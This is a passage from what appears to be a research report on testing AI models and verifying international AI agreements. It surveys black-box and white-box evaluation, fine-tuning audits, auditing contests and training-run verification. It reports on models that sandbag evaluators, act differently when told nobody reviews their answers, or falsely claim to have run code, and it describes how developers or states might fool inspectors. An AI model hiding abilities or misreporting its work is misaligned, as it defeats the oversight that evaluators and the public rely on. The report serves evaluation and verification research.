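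p ≈ 3/n

If a dangerous behaviour never appears in n queries, testers can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 queries without it, they can rule out rates above 1 in 1,000. Ruling out rates above 1 in a million would take 3 million queries. If users sent the model 10 million similar requests a day, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 could still mean almost 10,000 dangerous answers a day.

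Tests on long tasks give much weaker evidence because testers can run only a few attempts. AISI has often reported ten attempts at a simulated network attack. If a model fails all ten, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 26%. The attempts also may not be independent, because one fault in the testers' software could spoil them all.

More time, a larger budget and a faster connection all increase n. For short answers, log-probabilities reduce the number of queries that testers need.

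The 3/n rule covers only requests chosen in the same way as the tester's, so it doesn't help with inputs the tester never thought to try. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that warned users about obvious dangers unless its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. A tester who left out that detail could send 3,000 questions and get a proper warning every time. The calculation would be correct for questions like those, but it wouldn't apply when the instructions included that detail.

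Testers also can't try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens, far more than the number of particles in the known universe. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, so testers choose the inputs that seem relevant to them, but an attacker may choose different ones.

### Weak prompts, refusals and recognised tests

Even on the right task, a model's score depends on how well the testers draw out its abilities. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it includes writing prompts, supplying tools, allowing several attempts and sometimes fine-tuning. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a finding by the evaluator METR that on certain agent tasks, elicitation affected results much more than the model version did. A new model with poor prompts can therefore look weaker than an old one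 with good prompts. More time and the developer's own prompts would help testers draw out a model's abilities.

Refusals are easier to deal with if the developer cooperates. A helpful-only version of the model with the classifiers switched off removes most of them. Charnock and colleagues point out that the model's written reasoning can also show whether it declined a task or tried and failed. Testers who have only the public product lack both, and its usage limits may stop them from collecting enough answers for a statistically meaningful result.

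A model that recognises a test is harder to assess, because it may hide what it can do. Researchers call this sandbagging. In principle, a model could sandbag to pursue a goal of its own. A developer could also cause it, either deliberately, to get a model past its evaluators, or by accident, through training that was supposed to remove a dangerous ability but only hid it. Repeating the questions would only produce more poor answers. Testing a helpful-only version may not be enough either, since Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered underperforming. The model's written reasoning helps if it shows the sandbagging. If it does not, testers may have to examine the model's activations or try to bring out the ability by fine-tuning.

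### The case for deeper access

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the first full case that testers need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. Testers cannot try every input, so they have to use judgement to choose their questions, and standard question sets had repeatedly missed jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). A black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs, can prove that a failure exists by producing an example, but it cannot guarantee that there are no failures unless the testers add an assumption, such as that future requests will resemble the ones they tried. A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

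White-box access helps testers search for inputs that make a model fail. With gradients, a tester can calculate which change to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of trying changes one after another. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running such a search on an open-weight model and then trying the results on the closed models. Testers can also alter a model's activations directly, which may trigger a failure that would otherwise require a very unusual input. If the model withstands these changes, testers have stronger evidence that it is safe.

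Safety training often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, and a little fine-tuning can bring it back. Studying a model's internal representations could also provide evidence that an ability is absent. Casper and colleagues concluded that white-box audits are more useful than black-box audits, even for a model that the public will only use through an API.

Google claimed in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

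Their paper surveyed earlier research and did not compare testers with different levels of access on the same models. Some of its best evidence came from image models, where gradients are easier to use than they are with text. They acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive, and that nobody yet knew how to analyse a large model's internals thoroughly.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

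In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) started with Meta's Llama 3, an open-weight model, in its version with 8 billion weights. They used eight methods to make it "unlearn" biology that could help someone build a weapon, and saved eight checkpoints for each method. Adding one model released by other researchers gave them 65 models. They then compared how well five prompting methods and six methods that altered the models' weights or activations could recover the lost knowledge.

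Before unlearning, the model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After the highest-rated unlearning method, it answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompting method raised this only to 28%, but the best method of altering the model raised it to 66%. A tester who could only write prompts would have concluded that unlearning had removed the knowledge.

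Che and colleagues tried two kinds of fine-tuning, and the better of the two matched or beat the best prompting method on 64 of the 65 models. Researchers from AISI then applied a private prompting method that the rest of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The fine-tuning was quick, with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

The models had probably kept most of their biology knowledge, which fine-tuning then uncovered. A single step of fine-tuning raised the scores of models from six of the eight methods by more than 25 percentage points, and scores after fine-tuning rarely exceeded the original 70%. Some of the training examples came from biology papers, however, so fine-tuning could also have taught the models some biology. Testers of a new model usually have no earlier version to compare it with. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable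 Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions for separating what fine-tuning teaches from what it uncovers, and describes the distinction as essential for evaluating capabilities.

Ordinary customers may also be unable to reach an ability that appears only after fine-tuning. Che and colleagues therefore treat such results as a cautious estimate, one that errs on the high side, of what someone might one day achieve with a better prompt. The results measure the risk directly for open-weight or stolen models, because anyone who has a copy can fine-tune it. The study's main weakness is that all 65 models came from the same original, and others may respond differently.

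Kane and colleagues also used fine-tuning, but to find behaviours that a model shows only in certain circumstances. They trained five models with hidden undesirable behaviours, such as leaving tasks unfinished or ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning, and five matching models without them. Ten prompting methods failed to tell the two groups apart, with 100 answers per method from each model.

They then fine-tuned each model on 450 blatant examples of the bad habit but allowed only a small share of its weights to change. With 5% of the weights, the model that already had the habit showed it more strongly than its partner in all five pairs. The share matters because no model learns anything if too few weights can change, while every model learns the habit if all of them can, and the difference disappears.

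The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has not. Other researchers had used a large automated search to find prompts that triggered this, but the test prompts that Kane and colleagues used did not trigger it. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights they were training raised the false claims to 64% of the level reached by training all of those weights. Two behaviours that the automated search had failed to find, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, stayed at 0%.

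Testers can use Kane and colleagues' method without knowing what triggers a behaviour, but they must already suspect the behaviour. The researchers have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### A contest over hidden abilities

AISI, working with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, ran the closest thing to a realistic trial. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models and a second team had to work out which were hiding abilities. The first team had trained two of the models to imitate a weaker model unless the input contained a particular signal. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) had studied models of this kind. The other three hid no abilities, but two of them behaved oddly in ways that might arouse suspicion, and the third was a small model with extra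 layers that did nothing except make it look larger.

In the first phase, the testers had the weights and could write prompts, read transcripts and examine activations, but they could not train the models. They had 160 person-hours, about a working week for a team of three or four. They judged one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they recommended releasing was hiding its abilities.

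In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They recognised that the model they had recommended was guilty, and they cleared one of the honest models. But they became less sure about the other guilty model, which they had correctly identified earlier. Two of their five judgements were correct, still slightly worse than chance.

Fine-tuning was more powerful than this score suggests. Training on a single correct example of a task restored the full performance of both models that had been hiding abilities. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so testers could not treat every improvement as a sign of concealment. This matters less for an institute that only wants to know what a model can do than it did in the contest, because the institute can measure the higher score without working out why the earlier one was lower.

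The testers also ran out of time before they could fine-tune one of the honest models or try a correct example of the hacking task on which the second guilty model was underperforming. Later analysis suggested that they would probably have judged both models correctly if they had done so.

Examining activations helped less than fine-tuning. Small classifiers that check activations for signs of deception correctly flagged one of the deceptive models on many tasks, but they also responded to unusual behaviour in honest models. The testers did not trust the classifiers enough to rely on them, although doing so would have improved their judgements somewhat.

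The contest had only two deliberately underperforming models and one team of testers, so its results cannot show how often such methods would succeed in general. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities a model shows only when given a signal may be easier to restore than ones it hides for its own reasons. But their models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it in writing, which may have made them harder to detect.

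### When better prompts win

Two other studies give less support to white-box methods. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secrets: a word, a coded instruction and the user's gender. Smaller models then used different tools to try to guess each secret.

Black-box tools worked best. When the researchers wrote the beginning of a revealing answer and let the model finish it, the smaller models guessed two of the three kinds of secrets more than 90% of the time. Reading activations also helped, but less, partly because a model that refuses a question may not use its secret internally. An earlier draft of the study made white-box methods look unrealistically good at finding the secret word, because training had left unusual traces in the activations. Most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers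 mixed in unrelated conversations.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained the models not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

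| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus the best black-box tool, in which a second model wrote many varied text openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat plus similar tools that began the model's answer or had it write the user's side | 51.6% and 53.2% |
| Chat plus a white-box tool that altered activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

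On the easiest group of models, the success rate averaged 46.9% across the five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. In one case, a white-box tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts helped the agent find a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 for chat alone. With each of two improved black-box tools, the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts.

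Much of the agent's difficulty was in using the evidence. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, the white-box tool pointed to concepts from competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The tool meant to make models more honest led some of them to report faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

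These results are consistent with those on fine-tuning, which *AuditBench* did not test. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Kane and colleagues took seven models made by the same method from a smaller base model, and fine-tuning separated all seven from the unmodified original. But they had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly and knew roughly what to look for, whereas the agent in *AuditBench* had to work out the behaviour with no prior information about it.

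White-box methods have also found bias that a black-box test missed. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that changes how strongly a model represents a concept internally and measures the effect on its decisions. The method often revealed substantial bias where a standard black-box test showed little. A different black-box test then confirmed the bias, so a tester with better questions might have found it without white-box access.

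### How much could testers recover without going deeper?

Developers who want to limit access can argue that testers should first make full use of the helpful-only versions, written reasoning and extra time they can already get. The studies of secrets and hidden behaviours support this view, because better prompting found more than most white-box tools did. A large enough search also found the false claims by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with prompts alone. But this still requires more than ordinary API access. Cywiński and colleagues count letting a tester complete the user's side of a conversation as a non-standard form of black-box access.

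Helpful-only versions don't refuse requests, but they may still sandbag. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models not to refuse, which is similar to how a developer makes a helpful-only version. This did not restore the hidden abilities, but training on correct examples of the task did. An institute with a helpful-only version could therefore still underestimate a model's abilities. Reading those models' written reasoning would not have helped either, because they did not need to reason about holding back.

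More time would help with nearly every cause of false negatives, even for testers with deeper access, as the contest showed. But testers who can only prompt the model do not know when they have searched long enough. None of these experiments compared two groups of testers on the same model, one with a helpful-only version, full reasoning and several weeks, and the other with the ability to fine-tune. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap the first group could close.

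The strongest evidence for giving testers deeper access comes from fine-tuning. In separate experiments, it recovered suppressed knowledge, restored deliberately hidden abilities and exposed behaviours that prompting had missed. The evidence for reading activations is weaker. Activations sometimes provide useful clues, but testers struggle to interpret them, and the best prompting tools have usually done better. Casper and colleagues were right that black-box tests can miss a great deal, but later experiments support only some of their hopes for white-box methods.

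All of these experiments used open-weight models, and researchers had planted most of the behaviours they were looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that develop during ordinary training. The size of the advantage on the leading closed models is unknown. Testers could measure it by fine-tuning a closed model through the developer's interface, without receiving its weights.

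## What would inspectors have to establish under a treaty?

The institutes test what a model can do once a developer has supplied or published it. Treaty inspectors would need to find out what a state and its companies have done. They would have to know which chips a party owns, which models it has trained on them and which models it uses.

### An invented clause

A hypothetical treaty might prohibit any training run above 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) "without prior evaluation." This example takes "prior" to mean before the developer deploys the model, so inspectors would evaluate the finished model. If it meant before training, they would have only a plan or an earlier model to examine, so a real treaty would need clearer wording.

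An H100 chip can carry out up to about 10^15 operations per second in training. If it averages 40% of that, the limit corresponds to

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million days of work for one chip. A developer could reach the limit with 32,000 chips in three months, or with 3,200 chips in two and a half years.

Inspectors would have to confirm five claims to conclude that a party had obeyed the clause. The last column of the table assumes a perfect capability test, one that reveals every ability of the model.

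| Claim | Evidence needed | What a perfect capability test would add |
|---|---|---|
| The party has declared every large chip cluster | Records of chip production and sales, access to declared and suspected sites, reports from insiders | Nothing direct |
| It has declared every large run on those clusters | Logs of chip use, the code that ran, access to the data centres | Nothing direct |
| Each run was of the stated size | Training record, code, checkpoints | A rough hint |
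| The model that inspectors evaluated is the one the run produced | Training record, including the final checkpoint, and the weights of the model under test | Nothing, because a test cannot show where a model came from |
| The party has deployed that same model | Weights and settings on the machines that serve users, access to those machines | Some help, if inspectors can query the deployed model |

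A party could submit an accurate record of everything on its declared clusters and train another model somewhere else. Public information would not rule this out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, identified the sites of just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although Epoch looked only for large facilities.

Undeclared runs could also take place on declared clusters. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days in a year, and a run at the limit uses about 8% of them. Inspectors who had accounted for 90% of that chip time could still have missed such a run.

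Capability tests give only a rough idea of how much computation a training run used. Suppose a developer declares a model with 200 billion weights, trained on 80 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per weight per token, the run took 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the limit. If the developer had really used 160 trillion tokens, the run would have taken 1.9 × 10^26. The only sign might be a better test score, which the developer could attribute to better data.

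The developer might also submit the wrong model, such as an early checkpoint or a weaker version. The test results could then be correct but not apply to the model that matters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors repeat part of the training and compare a hash of the resulting weights with a hash of the model under test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one weight changes. They add that if developers must modify models between outside testing and release, a treaty could limit how much they may change and require a tamper-resistant history of the changes.

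Testing helps most with the deployed model, because inspectors can repeat the evaluation through the public service and compare the answers. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that this would miss large private deployments, such as those used for cyberattacks or unsafe research. A dishonest operator might also recognise the inspectors by their prompts or internet addresses and send them answers from a different model. Even matching weights may not be enough, because a company can make the same checkpoint riskier by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter, as Brundage and colleagues explain.

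Capability tests could also provide indirect evidence of hidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including evaluating models for unexplained capability gains. If a company's new model were far better than its declared computing power and methods would suggest, inspectors would have a reason to investigate. They could not tell from the test whether the cause was a hidden training run, a forbidden discovery or a permitted improvement. They also could not test a model that a party kept entirely secret.

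### Dividing verification into subgoals

Baker and colleagues offer a general version of such a list. They started from a distinction used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that a state's declarations are correct and that they are complete. For AI, they arrived at four subgoals:

- **1.A:** The party's declared models and outputs came about in the way it says.
- **1.B:** The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
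- **2.A:** Nobody has made undeclared large-scale use of declared clusters.
- **2.B:** There are no undeclared large clusters, including scattered chips that add up to one.

If all four statements are true, the party has not broken the rules on a large scale. In the invented clause, the size of the run and the identity of the evaluated and deployed models fall under the accuracy of declarations (1.A), and the capability test falls under required properties (1.B). An inspector could therefore have a perfect set of evaluations and, as Baker and colleagues note, still not know about hidden models that needed testing.

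A party that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch a false training record, a forbidden property or an undeclared run on a declared cluster 95% of the time, but a hidden cluster only 30% of the time. The party would build the hidden cluster, and inspectors would have about a 30% chance of detecting the violation, however good their capability tests were.

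This weakest-link rule is an approximation, because a party could also combine smaller violations. It might carry out 6 × 10^25 operations on hidden chips, then move the checkpoint to a declared data centre and secretly do another 6 × 10^25 there. Together the two parts would exceed the limit in the invented clause, though neither would alone. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the treaty's limit. In this example, each part would then exceed the threshold.

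Baker and colleagues' report is a RAND working paper that had not been through formal peer review, and it draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. Readers can check the logic of the four subgoals, but it is much less certain that inspectors could achieve them. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually do so by several independent methods, but that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies. They consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

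Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem by what can happen to chips. Someone could use monitored chips for a forbidden purpose, newly made chips could bypass the monitoring system, or existing chips could stay hidden. Separating new chips from existing ones is useful because, if inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only when a party joined the treaty. The division is less useful for questions about models, such as whether the evaluated model is the deployed one.

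They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found more attention to monitored chips than to how chips could be acquired or hidden. They also argue that if violations came to require less computing power, the search for hidden chips would fail first, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. A ban on certain AI research would be an extreme case. Scher cites an estimate that about half the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

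The subgoals also help show how much of the problem a technical proposal covers. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to produce raw evidence of how the chips in a known cluster were used. The method does not cover undeclared clusters, so even if it worked completely, it would not help inspectors find them, which may be the weakest part of verification.

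Scher and Thiergart organise their survey around three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that evaluations are authentic. For evaluations, inspectors need the right model, protection for both sides' secrets, and a test that measures what it is meant to measure. They consider the first two of these needs nearly solved in theory for basic tests, though existing chips may not be secure enough. They expect good tests to take much longer, partly because elicitation is still difficult. Inspectors would therefore need better capability tests as well as the evidence in the table.

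### If the state and the developer deceive together

AISI and CAISI place a good deal of trust in developers. When OpenAI gave AISI a helpful-only version of a model, or Anthropic gave it a checkpoint, AISI had little public means of proving it had received the right files. This trust is reasonable when the developer wants help finding weaknesses. Scher and Thiergart observe that current outside evaluations rely almost entirely on developers not acting as adversaries, and that developer-reported results provide "very little confidence" on their own.

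*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts a method as verification only if it could directly detect violations by a party that is trying to hide them. The method should also work early enough to prevent that party from gaining a meaningful advantage. An inspector who discovered a forbidden training run a year after the model had gone into military use would have evidence of a violation, but the treaty would already have failed in its purpose.

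The developer's own government might help it deceive inspectors. At home, a government can usually demand records from a company and punish it for lying. Under a treaty, the same government could order the company to lie, declare its records secret or prevent its employees from speaking to inspectors. A foreign state would then have little reason to accept a clean test result from that government's institute.

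Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and possibly billions more on hiding it. Such a state could use methods that a company would reject as wasteful, such as training 20% more slowly to make the chips' activity look like ordinary use of a finished model. Scher and Thiergart therefore want verification to make violations enormously harder, for example by slowing a forbidden training run more than 100-fold, so that a three-month run would take over 25 years.

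Inspectors would have to check a party's documents because the party might be cheating. It could have forged a training log or tampered with the device that recorded it. Inspectors would also have to interpret a refusal differently. Anthropic broke no rule when it released Claude 3 before AISI could test it. Baker and colleagues suggest that under a treaty, inspectors could presume any party refusing to cooperate is hiding a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

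A joint deception would be hard to keep secret, however, because many people would have to take part. Researchers, officials, construction workers, maintenance staff, suppliers and accountants might know something about a hidden data centre, and any of them could report it if they had a safe way to do so. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state could block employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy.

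Inspectors would also meet developers who were honest, or who had broken a rule without their government's knowledge. Scher distinguishes between secret state projects, established companies that generally obey the law, and academics or small groups acting on their own. Monitoring at known offices and data centres might be enough for an established company, but inspectors would have to discover a secret state project before they could monitor it.

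### Four levels of assurance

The audit scheme from Brundage and colleagues shows how much more evidence auditors need once they stop trusting the company. Its AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how confident auditors can be in their conclusions about a company. The similarly named access levels from Charnock and colleagues, AL1 to AL3, describe what a tester of a model receives. A tester with AL3 access could examine every activation in a model but would still have to trust the developer that it was the right model.

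| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, a small amount of internal information | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing power, staff interviews | The samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them |
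| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, detailed computing records, authority to examine any area | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, training data, weights, short-notice inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

At AAL-1, auditors of a company covered by the invented clause could carry out the evaluation. At AAL-2, they could also compare statistical signatures of the evaluated and deployed models to confirm that the two match. They would need AAL-3 to get the computing records that could rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size. A very sceptical government would still have reason to doubt those records, because the company might have interfered with the monitoring equipment or obtained compromised chips.

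AAL-4 is meant to withstand that kind of deception, and Brundage and colleagues call its results "treaty-grade". Several independently selected teams, working separately, would take sample chips apart to look for tampering, attack their own verification systems to find flaws, and offer rewards to employees who revealed undeclared computing power. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-4 might become feasible by late 2027 if major investment began soon.

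Very uncertain estimates put the cost of an audit at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, and at several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. Even the higher figure is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so technical readiness and the company's consent are probably greater obstacles than money.

But these audits cover only companies. If a state trained a model in a military data centre with its own staff, even a flawless AAL-4 audit of every private developer in the country might not detect it. To verify the invented clause, inspectors would also need the right to inspect the state's own sites.

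### What testing and declarations could verify alone

Governments might reasonably start with a smaller agreement. They can already test models and exchange declarations, but much of the technology for stricter verification does not exist yet. If they insisted on proof against every possible deception, they might reach no agreement. Baker and colleagues also accept that some narrow rules do not require all four subgoals.

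Testing and declarations could be enough for these kinds of rules:

- **Rules about published weights.** If parties agreed not to publish models with certain dangerous abilities, any of them could download a published model and test it. They could miss an ability, but the developer could not give them a different model from everyone else's.
- **Rules about public services.** If parties agreed that public chatbots must refuse certain requests, inspectors could open ordinary accounts and try them. They would need to disguise their tests, and their results would apply only to the version they had used.
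- **Promises to do something visible.** If a party promised to hold a joint test, send a report or give others access to a model, the others would know whether they had received it. They would need further evidence only if it mattered that the report was complete or that the model was exactly the one promised.

A limit on how many chips a party may own is also simple, but inspectors could not verify it from declarations alone. They would have to search for undeclared clusters. They would not need to know what anyone did with the chips, and testing models would not help them.

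Testing and declarations would also not be enough for a rule against something a party could do in private, such as the invented clause. One argument for relying on them anyway is that a state with a very powerful model would want to benefit from using it, so others would eventually notice. Scher and Thiergart agree that some commercial and military uses would be easy to spot, but they add that two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, might remain hidden.

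The clause could be rewritten to fit what testing can show. Parties could agree not to offer the public any model that scores above a certain level on agreed tests until others have evaluated it. Inspectors would then not need to know how many operations training took or where it happened. They could test each new public model themselves and check whether the required evaluation had taken place. A state could still train a more powerful model and keep it for its own use without breaking the agreement.

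## How could weights, training records and code be checked?

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. They would load a saved checkpoint, train it on the data the training record lists next, and see whether the result matches the next saved checkpoint. This would test whether the run was as large as declared, as the invented clause requires, and would tie the finished model to that run. The method works only if the developer cannot rewrite the record after learning which parts inspectors will repeat.

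### Fixing the record in advance

A hash is a short code, typically 256 bits long, computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same one. A developer can therefore commit to a file by giving inspectors its hash, which reveals almost nothing about the contents. If the developer later presented a different file, inspectors would recompute the hash and see the mismatch.

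A training run produces many files, so developers can combine the files' hashes in a Merkle tree. They hash each checkpoint, then keep hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. A developer can then prove that one checkpoint belongs to a committed set of 1,000 by showing only that checkpoint and about ten hashes. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) combined such a tree with spot checks between checkpoints.

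Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapted earlier work on "proof of learning" for governments that do not trust each other. That work was meant to settle who owned a model, and it assumed that a cheat would use less computing power than the original training run. A state hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use twice as much. Shavit suggested that developers commit to the settings and data before training starts, when they cannot yet know which weights the run will produce. He left open how to make such a scheme provably secure.

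*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets two conditions for a trustworthy training record. It must be faithful, meaning the declared data and settings lead from each checkpoint to the next. It must also be unique, meaning the developer cannot construct a second, false record that leads to the same final weights. Without uniqueness, a developer could claim that a finished model was its random starting point, or design data that pushes the weights towards a chosen target.

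To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed of the run from the data itself:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the items of training data, and r is a random number that lets the developer run more than one experiment on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Altering one item changes the whole order. The developer therefore cannot design an item to have a particular effect at a particular point in training, because it does not know what the weights will be then.

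### From one checkpoint to the next

A check of a declared run could go as follows:

1. The developer commits to the data, code and settings before training.
2. It saves checkpoints at agreed intervals and commits to them during the run.
3. Inspectors then choose segments, the stretches between neighbouring checkpoints, at random.
4. The developer supplies the checkpoints, data and code for those segments, and inspectors compare their hashes with the commitments.
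5. Inspectors re-run each segment and compare their final weights with the developer's.

The random choice has to come after the commitment. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, picks the segments to check using a number that does not exist until then, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. It does this after every epoch (a pass through the data), so the scientist can delete the checkpoints that nobody will check.

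A checkpoint must also contain more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which checks fine-tuning done by outside contractors, also saves the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, the schedule for the step size, the state of the random number generators and the position in the data. Without these, even an honest re-run would diverge from the original. But hashing irrelevant details can cause false mismatches. An early version of the system in *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) included a counter and a label in the hash, so two runs with identical updates appeared to differ.

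The inspectors' final weights will rarely match the developer's exactly, so they need a measure of how far apart the two are. Choi and colleagues use

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ ÷ average distance moved

W is the developer's weights at the end of the segment, Ŵ is the inspectors', and ‖Ŵ − W‖ is the distance between them. The average distance moved is how far, on average, the two sets of weights moved from their shared starting checkpoint. Inspectors accept the segment if the error is below an agreed tolerance.

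### A worked example

Suppose a developer declares a model with 500 billion weights (N = 5 × 10¹¹), trained on 20 trillion tokens (D = 2 × 10¹³). The rule of thumb of six operations per weight and token counts two for the model's prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and four for computing the gradient. It gives

6 × N × D = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

This estimate assumes a standard design. For models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, N should include only the weights used.

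If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 20,000 chips perform 8 × 10¹⁸ a second. They would need 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days, to perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the log records 174 days of use, half the chip time is unexplained. If the developer had used that time to train the same model further, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, above the invented clause's limit.

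The explanation could also be innocent, since the chips may have run at half the assumed speed or the developer may have repeated work after breakdowns. Baker and colleagues note that the share of a chip's capacity in use can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and how well engineers have adapted the code. Inspectors could time the declared code on the same kind of chip. If the code reached the assumed speed, the developer would have to account for the other 87 days.

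A dishonest developer might try to fill the gap with invented work. Baker and colleagues describe developers declaring the same job several times, or submitting code that includes useless calculations they never ran. Inspectors could look for duplicates and examine the code for padding, but Baker and colleagues expect padding to be harder to detect. One possible clue is a model that performs worse than its declared computing power would predict.

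Now suppose the run has 1,000 segments, 20 of which are false, and inspectors re-run 100 at random. Each false segment has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 20 are left out is about 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so inspectors have about an 88% chance of re-running at least one. The table gives the chances for other cases.

| False segments out of 1,000 | Re-run 10 (1% of the training cost) | Re-run 100 (10%) | Re-run 300 (30%) |
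|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 83% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 99.9% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise a false segment whenever they re-run one. Random checks are good at exposing a record that is false throughout, but if a developer needs to falsify only one segment, they will usually miss it.

### The cost of re-running

Re-running 100 segments would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 174 days on 1,000 chips. Each segment starts from its own checkpoint, so inspectors with more chips could run more segments at once and finish sooner. Storing the checkpoints is also expensive. At 12 bytes per weight, for the weight itself and two running averages, one checkpoint takes up 6 terabytes and 1,000 take up 6 petabytes. Shavit thought developers would comply much more readily if checks added 1% to the cost of training than if they added 20%.

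Inspectors also need suitable hardware, but Choi and colleagues point out that inspectors may be unable to obtain a developer's specialised or very expensive machines. The developer could instead repeat a suspicious segment of training on its own cluster and save checkpoints more often. Inspectors would then choose a shorter segment and ask the developer to repeat that, until the remaining segment was small enough for them to check themselves.

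Tests that need less computation can help inspectors decide where to look. Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly memorise the text they have just processed in training. A model predicts that text better than similar text it has not seen, and the advantage is usually greatest at the next checkpoint. Inspectors can measure this advantage by running the model on a small sample of the declared data, without any training. With a 1% sample, this test and the check of the data order together take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

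Choi and colleagues tried the test on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. They joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from before the join. They also made fake checkpoints by averaging real ones, and these lacked the usual traces of recent data. The test could also estimate how much of the declared data a developer had skipped.

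The test could not detect undeclared extra data, however, because inspectors would not know which text to check. Re-running the training did reveal the extra data, even when the researchers had added just 5% computer code to one segment. The extra data also made the weights move unusually far, which could help inspectors find the segment to re-run. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data added to a few segments would escape these checks.

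### Checking every update

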